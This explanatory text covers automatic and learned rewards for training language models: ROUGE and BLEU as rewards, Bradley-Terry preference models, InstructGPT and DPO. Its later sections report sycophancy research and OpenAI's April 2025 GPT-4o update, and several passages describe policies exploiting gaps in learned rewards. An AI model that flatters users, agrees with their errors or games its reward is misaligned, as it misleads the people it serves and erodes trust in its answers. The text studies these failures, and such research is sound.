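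Scialom and colleagues then compared ROUGE scores with readers' ratings, from 1 to 10, of these three models' summaries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE's correlation with the ratings was between 0.12 and 0.14 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. The readability and relevance ratings correlated with each other at 0.77, so ROUGE's low correlations were not simply due to noisy ratings.

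Scialom and colleagues instead tested whether a summary contains the answers to questions. A program masks a name in a sentence, and a question-answering network predicts the name from the summary. The score is the probability the network assigns to the right name. It correlated with readability at 0.19 and with relevance at 0.23 when the questions came from the reference summary, and at 0.33 and 0.31 when they came from the article. They then fitted a weighted sum of question-answering scores and ROUGE-L to the human ratings. ROUGE-L had a positive weight, so it added some information that the other scores lacked. The researchers report that models trained with this sum as the reward did better than models trained with ROUGE, in both human and automatic evaluation.

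Böhm and colleagues used more data, with ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary from each of four systems and a human reference, and five crowd workers had rated each summary. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.31 for the usual form of BLEU. These correlations are higher than those Scialom and colleagues found on other summaries and ratings, but still low.

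A reward has to pick out the best answers, so Böhm and colleagues also counted how often each metric did so. They called a summary good if its average human rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two for its article. Only about 40 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE or BLEU identified as good met this standard. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries with lower ratings.

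Böhm and colleagues then trained a replacement for the overlap metrics on the same few thousand rated summaries. The best version used BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into numerical representations, with a small network on top that scored each summary against its article, without a reference. Training it to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher worked better than training it to predict the ratings themselves. On held-out summaries, its scores correlated significantly better with human ratings than those of any overlap metric. Böhm and colleagues report that summarisers trained on this reward also received higher human ratings than those trained on ROUGE, which the field had relied on for fifteen years. Stiennon and colleagues later repeated the comparison with much larger models.

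### When BLEU works as a reward

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU again with modern language models and requests of every kind. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two models and choose the better answer, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references for each prompt, BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher in 74.2 per cent of cases. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the user's choice in 65.1 per cent. Two strong preference models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, reached 76.7 and 77.6 per cent, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6 for the larger one.

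One example shows how scoring by word overlap can reward a correct fact. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. An answer that included 6.1 scored 0.18, while one that gave 6.955 billion scored 0.10.

Agreement on such pairs does not guarantee a good reward, because the two answers in a pair usually come from different chatbots and may differ more than several attempts by the same one. So Chang and colleagues also trained on BLEU. They selected the 5,000 prompts, out of a pool of 50,000, on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Using GRPO with eight answers per prompt, they trained once with BLEU as the reward and once with the 8-billion-parameter preference model. For comparison they fine-tuned another copy on the reference answers directly. The Llama model first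 went through fine-tuning on the whole pool, because it could barely handle chat prompts. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, with a language model as judge:

| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuned on references | BLEU as reward | Preference model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
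| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Using BLEU as the reward produced most of the preference model's gain on the larger Qwen model and about 60 per cent of it on the smaller one. With Llama, plain fine-tuning beat both rewards. A random reward raised the larger Qwen model's average by only 1 point and lowered the smaller one's by more than 4, so reinforcement learning by itself did not produce the improvement.

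Two team members who had not seen the outputs compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced them. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs and the other in 52.5 per cent, so the second reader preferred the answer from the model trained on the preference model in nearly half the pairs. This is compatible with equal quality but is weak evidence for it. In an automatic check of factual claims, BLEU-trained answers were more accurate than the others on two sets of questions, and about as accurate as those from the model trained on the preference model on a third.

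After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27.1 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6 per cent, although the word appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the references. When the preference model supplied the reward, the most common opening was "Sure!". BLEU could hardly have rewarded "Certainly!", so Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had from pretraining.

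The formula was essentially the one from 2002 and would still score "The drug did reduce deaths" above the faithful paraphrase, but several other conditions had changed. Ranzato and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with 128 hidden units in the main model, whereas the Qwen models had billions of parameters and wrote fluent text before reinforcement learning. If all eight answers to a prompt are readable, a metric that ignores readability does less harm, and differences in overlap are more likely to reflect content and format. Training also lasted only 1,250 updates (5,000 prompts in batches of four), which left the policy limited opportunity to find answers that overlap well but read badly. *BLEUBERI* credits stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms, but its experiments do not separate the contributions of all three.

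The evidence is strongest for the effect of the references. When Chang and colleagues used a single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72 per cent of the time. With one from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement fell to 60.9 per cent, worse than always choosing the longer answer. Length also mattered. Agreement was only 69.5 per cent with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. By contrast, replacing BLEU with ROUGE-L, or with a metric that uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, made little difference.

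The older results fit this pattern. When Böhm and colleagues compared summaries with the reference using neural representations instead of word counts, the correlation with human ratings rose only to between 0.31 and 0.33. Most large summarisation datasets had a single reference for each document, so a good summary that stressed other points would score badly however it was compared. Scialom and colleagues' question-answering score improved when they took the questions from the article instead of the reference, though a second version of the score changed little.

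How the choice of references affects training is less certain. In the main experiments, people wrote 45.2 per cent of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. In a separate test on the larger Qwen model, references from Claude and o4-mini produced models as good as the one trained with the preference model. But across all the reference writers tested, the correlation between agreement with users and the quality of the trained model was only 0.34, which is weak evidence with so few writers. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

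References written by a strong language model also make the score reflect human judgement. Claude and GPT-4o were already trained on people's preferences, so a model that learns to resemble their answers inherits some of that training without needing a preference model. This works only while the references are better than what the model would write unaided. Once the model can write a better answer, BLEU penalises it wherever the improved wording differs from the reference.

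## Learning the metric from human comparisons

A metric that doesn't use a reference text needs another standard of quality, usually people's choices between pairs of outputs. A preference model learns from thousands of these choices how to score outputs. Böhm and colleagues' replacement for ROUGE was an early example.

### Why people compare

Stiennon and colleagues show two machine-written summaries of the beach post. In one, the man has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. The other adds that it is his first date and that they are cycling there, mentions his nerves and ends with a thank-you. A reader can usually choose between them quickly. Marking each out of ten is harder, because a seven has no set meaning. To write a formula that produced the right marks, someone would have to decide how many points the mention of cycling is worth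 and whether to deduct any for the thank-you.

Nobody on the project had such a formula. The labellers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with a note that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. Labellers had to learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

Comparing also removes a common source of noise. A labeller who takes two points off every mark, or who grows stricter during the afternoon, still chooses the same summary from a pair, because both summaries lose the same amount. However, a single choice shows only which summary is better, not by how much.

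In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to build a scale from paired judgements. Two years later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating tournament players from their results. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the version now called the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train on goals that a person can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for the behaviour that nobody watched. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well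 as robots trained on the tasks' true reward. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a skill that would be hard to reward by formula.

They used comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. In a separate test without people, they fitted the network to either comparisons or the true scores. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the scores varied so much in scale, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on human consistency than on any general advantage in fitting a network.

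### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by p_A gives

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The difference equals the log odds, ln [P/(1 − P)].

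Suppose 73 per cent of labellers choose a full summary of the beach post over one that omits the man's question. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so the gap in score is ln 2.7, or about 1.0. Suppose 73 per cent also choose the summary without the question over one that wrongly says the couple are driving to the beach. That gap is also about 1.0, so the full summary scores about 2.0 higher than the false one. Since σ(2.0) is 0.88, the model predicts that 88 per cent of labellers would choose the full summary over the false one, even though nobody has compared the two.

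A chess player keeps one rating, but a policy constantly writes new summaries, so a preference model has to compute r from the text. Stiennon and colleagues took their fine-tuned summariser and added an output layer that produces a single number for a post and its summary. Training then adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

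loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Write Δ for r_chosen − r_rejected. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). The gradient for the network's weights is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected]

Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen summary. The size of the push, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model had given to the summary the labeller rejected, so the largest corrections come from the choices it predicted worst:

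| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

If 100 labellers compare the same pair and 73 choose A, then 73 pushes of size 1 − σ raise the gap and 27 pushes of size σ lower it. The pushes balance at σ = 0.73, so the gap settles at the log odds of the labellers' choices. If all 100 agree, no finite gap balances the pushes, so the gap would grow for as long as training lasts. Stiennon and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons.

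A labeller who clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair causes an outsized correction, because the model gave that choice almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability above 5 per cent. For a pair with a gap of 6, a mistaken click then causes a correction of about 0.04 instead of nearly 1.

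### Scores without a zero

Adding 5 to both scores changes neither their difference nor the loss, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. By convention, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with answers written by labellers in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Nobody compares a summary of the beach post with a summary of a post about fleas, so scores of 2 and 1 for them don't show which is better. The overall level of the scores for each post doesn't affect the optimal policy either.

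The size of the gap between two answers' scores determines how far training shifts the policy. A lead of 1.0 means that 73 per cent of people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer. At the optimum, that lead multiplies the answer's odds against the other by exp(1.0/β). For β = 1 this factor is 2.7, the same as the odds that a person prefers the answer. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, which gives a factor of exp(20), about 485 million. If training reached the optimum, a summary that 73 per cent of people prefer would almost completely displace its rival, much as if everyone had preferred it.

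### How choices add up to a judgement

In the example with the three summaries, the labellers' choices implied that an invented fact is worse than a missing question, and how much worse, though none of them said so. With thousands of pairs, a network can learn many such trade-offs at once by fitting whichever ones best predict the labellers' choices. These can include trade-offs that nobody could name or has written as a formula.

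The argument needs four premises. People's choices must reflect quality, and a single number must be able to represent it. The pairs must include the trade-offs that matter, because if no pair sets accuracy against completeness, the choices can't show how to weigh one against the other. Finally, the network must generalise to outputs that nobody compared. Choices reflect quality less reliably when raters disagree with one another or enjoy flattery. The scoring model can also fail, because a single number can't represent quality in some simple examples and the network stops generalising on unusual outputs.

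### When one number is not enough

A single score puts all outputs in a line. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Even one careful reader can break this rule. Suppose she ranks three summaries on three qualities, with 3 as the best, and always chooses the summary that wins on two of them:

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
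| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Labellers' preferences can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. If 73 per cent of choices for each pair followed this cycle, the best-fitting scores for the three outputs would be equal. The preference model would then predict 50 per cent for every pair and fail to capture the regular pattern in the choices.

Scores can also fail when preferences are not circular. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one misspells "beach", and 95 per cent of people choose the correct one. When the correct one is compared with a third, quite different summary, people split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the correct summary and the third one equal scores, and so predict that 95 per cent of people would choose the third over the misspelt one. In practice, many people who preferred the first summary's content would forgive the spelling, and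 the vote might be nearly even. The fitted scores would be a compromise that misstates at least one gap, and training is affected by the sizes of the gaps as well as the order of the scores.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert relates such failures to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, including one that rules out circularity, a single utility function can represent them. Lambert argues that the preferences used in this kind of training satisfy essentially none of the axioms. They change over time and with the framing of the question, combine several dimensions, and can be circular when the choice is complex. This argument shows that a single score can lose information, but measuring how much requires data.

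### Learning to summarise

The data come from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. They then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary they preferred and how confident they were. The preference model used only the preference, not the confidence.

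The project collected 64,832 comparisons in successive batches. The earliest batches compared summaries written by humans or supervised models, and later ones included summaries from policies trained on earlier preference models. In more than 8,000 pairs, both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning.

Labellers agreed with each other on 72 per cent of the training pairs that several of them judged. The researchers did most of their own labelling on summaries from a small supervised model. On those summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. When the researchers discussed the cases, their agreement reached about 95 per cent. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably oversights rather than differences of taste, although discussion also encourages people to agree.

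Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained on the preference model's scores, to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size, the figure was 43 per cent. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Labellers gave 45 per cent of its summaries the top mark of seven, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the human-written summaries.

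Part of the gain came from length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries within the limit. To estimate how much, the researchers predicted people's choices from which policy wrote each summary and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the length term to zero. This lowered the larger policy's win rate against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

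The experiment also does not show that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not spend as many hours collecting excellent written summaries for supervised training.

### Predicting choices and improving summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each metric picked the same summary as a labeller. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, as they do in reinforcement learning:

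| Agreement with a labeller, per cent | Small supervised model's summaries | Large supervised model's summaries | Large feedback-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Preference model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Preference model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

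The larger preference model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, which would be unlikely if circular choices were common. A vote among several labellers was somewhat more accurate, at 74.4 per cent on the small supervised model's summaries, so the preference model still missed some of the preferences that labellers shared. That could be due to too little data as easily as to the limits of scoring each summary with a single number. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, and doubling the size of the preference model raised it by about 1.8 per cent.

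ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57 per cent of the time on the supervised models' summaries, but only about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, on the feedback-trained model's summaries. Some of the fall may be because the latter pairs were harder to judge, since people also seemed to agree with each other less on them, though with a margin of error of about 6 points. The larger preference model stayed well above chance. Once the summaries were good, ROUGE was useless for guiding further improvement. The feedback-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, although people preferred their summaries.

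The researchers then drew up to 2,048 candidate summaries per post from the small supervised model and used each metric to select the one it scored highest. Human judges found that quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the three preference models tested. The preference models also had limits. When a policy was optimized far enough against an early one, its summaries scored higher but people liked them less.

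### Small changes to a summary

To find out what the preference models responded to, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time. The larger preference model scored it higher 82.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one 79.4 per cent. The researchers also reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing. The larger model scored the original higher in 97.2 per cent of cases and the smaller one in 92.9 per cent. A metric that counts shared words would give both versions nearly the same score.

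Individual edits show both the metric's sensitivity and its limits. One summary wrongly said that the writer no longer liked a girl he had a crush on, and correcting this raised the score by 0.64. In another case, a friend had smashed the writer's phone over a picture of a tarantula, and an editor changed the summary to say the writer had lost a good phone rather than "a good friend". This lowered the score by 0.64, equivalent to predicting that 65 per cent of people would prefer the unedited version.

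The larger preference model's clearest error was to give longer summaries more credit than people's choices justified. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time. The paper's appendix gives 76.2 and 66.0 per cent, which reduces the difference from 14 points to 10. When an improvement made the summary longer, the two rates were nearly equal, at 88.6 per cent for people and 89.2 per cent for the model.

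### Unfamiliar outputs

The preference models had learned only from summaries of Reddit posts, but they also worked on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time and the smaller one 62.4 per cent, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time. The articles covered new subjects, though the task was still summarisation.

The models made more mistakes on unusual summaries. When one summary was the post's title and the other was the title written twice, the larger model scored the single title higher only 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for the smaller one. The larger model did better on another test, which used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the human-written summaries. The smaller model scored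 the altered version higher in about two-thirds of cases, and the larger one in about a quarter. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where such a question is often appropriate, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward it everywhere.

Training itself produces unfamiliar outputs, because it moves the policy away from the answers people compared. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Gathering new comparisons during training prevented the policy from exploiting such gaps. The evidence therefore supports generalisation mainly to outputs similar to those people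 compared.

### From summaries to instructions

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever users asked for. To get more from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because the same answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and saved computation. They used preference models with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because training a preference model at the larger size could be unstable.

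The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which had not gone through the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3 per cent of the time. A preference model's accuracy can exceed these agreement rates. If every pair of outputs split labellers 84 to 16, two labellers would agree 73 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a given labeller 84 per cent of the time. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, 73 per cent agreement would limit accuracy to 73 per cent. For the first group, the true limit lies somewhere between 73 and 84 per cent.

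In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contract labellers into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of labellers in the held-out group with 69.6 per cent. So most of what the models learned was common to the labellers, who all worked from the same instructions.

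Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The labelling instructions changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore trained the preference model on a different order of priorities from the one they used to judge InstructGPT.

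### Training without a separate preference model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, π\* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

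The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing π\* with π, the policy in training, leaves a loss that contains no preference model:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β ln [π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)])

With β = 0.1, fitting a 73 per cent preference requires raising the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000.

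Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did as well as or better than existing methods with almost no tuning, and it is much simpler to run. Its basic form learns only from the answers in the dataset, while a separate preference model can score new answers the policy generates during training. They left open how the two approaches compare on inputs unlike the training data.

### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

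The basic method has changed little. Lambert reports that almost everyone still uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train on pairs of answers marked chosen and rejected, and keeps ratings of single answers as supplementary data. Many preference models, including the two that Chang and colleagues compared with BLEU, are larger than those used in 2020.

There are now several ways to collect choices. Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale without a tie for early versions of Claude, the public site Chatbot Arena lets users declare a tie, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers from different test models. Whether ties are allowed affects the data, because a labeller who cannot declare one has to turn indifference into a preference, and the loss weights that choice as heavily as a confident one.

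Developers can also build preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between answers. To teach a model to follow formatting instructions, they can ask it to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and mark the first answer as preferred. A program can check whether the answer meets the condition. Gehrmann notes that researchers commonly use existing evaluation metrics to generate training data for preference models, but pay little attention to which metrics they use. A preference model trained on this data inherits the metric's errors.

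Human comparisons remain expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000, and says that the data arrives in batches and that buyers and suppliers throw away much of the early work while they settle the instructions. Measuring preferences has also become a business. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell evaluations to companies.

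Developers use the resulting models to score answers during reinforcement learning and to choose among several drafts, mostly for requests that have no checkable answer. A specialised metric may do better than a general one on a narrow task. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. For English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o as a judge. For German into English, it did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o.

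Outsiders know little about how the leading laboratories collect their comparisons. Lambert calls this the most opaque part of post-training and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best of the few fully open examples. OpenAI published the complete labelling instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them. Without the instructions and the data, outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory's model learned what the labellers were told to prefer.

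## Whose judgement the comparisons carry, and what comes with it

The argument for preference models assumes that people's choices reflect quality, but a rater choosing between two answers may be following the developer's instructions, their own taste, or their judgement of which answer would do the user more good. These standards usually favour the same answer. For example, a summary of the beach post that leaves out the man's question is worse by all of them. When the standards differ, the dataset records only which answer the rater chose, not why, and the preference model learns to predict that choice.

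### Instructions and shortcuts

Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four summaries. According to the written instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information not in the post. The instructions did not mention copying.

After training on 60,000 of these labels, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, doing so 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preambles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. But they slightly preferred a simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained policy on 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

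The raters had some reason to like copies, because a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked summaries themselves, the copying policy was accurate on 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human summaries. But accuracy does not easily explain why raters also preferred copies to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source but had to read carefully to check a paraphrase.

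The agreement figures fit this explanation. On the Reddit task, two raters picked the same summary out of four 46 per cent of the time, a rater and a researcher 38 per cent, and two researchers 61 per cent. Chance would give 25 per cent. The raters therefore seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not hold. This is tentative, because the middle figure has a margin of error of 5 points. If so, more labels would have measured the raters' standard more precisely but not brought it closer to what the researchers wanted.

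An accident in the same project shows how well a metric can learn an explicit instruction given to raters. In a task about continuing stories cheerfully, the researchers told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward, while training still kept the policy close to natural language. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The metric had learned the written rule thoroughly, but it had no way to learn the researchers' unwritten expectation that a summary should do more than copy.

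### Answers that people like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. When a user merely questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

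To find out whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of named features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

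No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small lead. With the β of 0.05 from the summarisation work, a 56 per cent preference would multiply the favoured answer's odds by about 120 at the optimum.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by selecting each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 drafts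 according to another preference model.

The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors came from being persuaded, not from liking answers that agreed with them. A developer who wants to fix the data needs to know the cause, since fact-checking tools would help raters who are persuaded by false answers but might do little for those who are flattered by agreement.

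Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy the researchers measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and repeated the user's mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model cannot be its only source.

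More recent work suggests that people favour agreement less than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test examples. They then applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset that samples raters in five countries to study differences in values.

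The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

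In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with users who are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong. Those voters are real users choosing the answer they like, while the crowd workers for HH-RLHF were asked to imagine they had written the request. This difference in protocol probably matters, but the prompts and models also differed between datasets, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

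A preference model can learn to reward agreement with users who are wrong, even if the agreement in its training data was justified. If most users in the dataset are right, the model can predict choices fairly well by rewarding agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a preference model to test it.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

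OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. One update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

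Adding a reward can reverse the direction of training on a feature even if its weight is modest. Suppose the existing reward scores flattering answers 0.2 points below candid ones, and the thumbs reward scores them 0.6 points above. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the existing one 1 − w, the combined gap is

−0.2(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8w − 0.2

When w is above 0.25, the gap is positive and training makes flattery more common, because training reinforces features that go with higher scores. At lower weights, training makes flattery rarer. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

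The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage were good. But these measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

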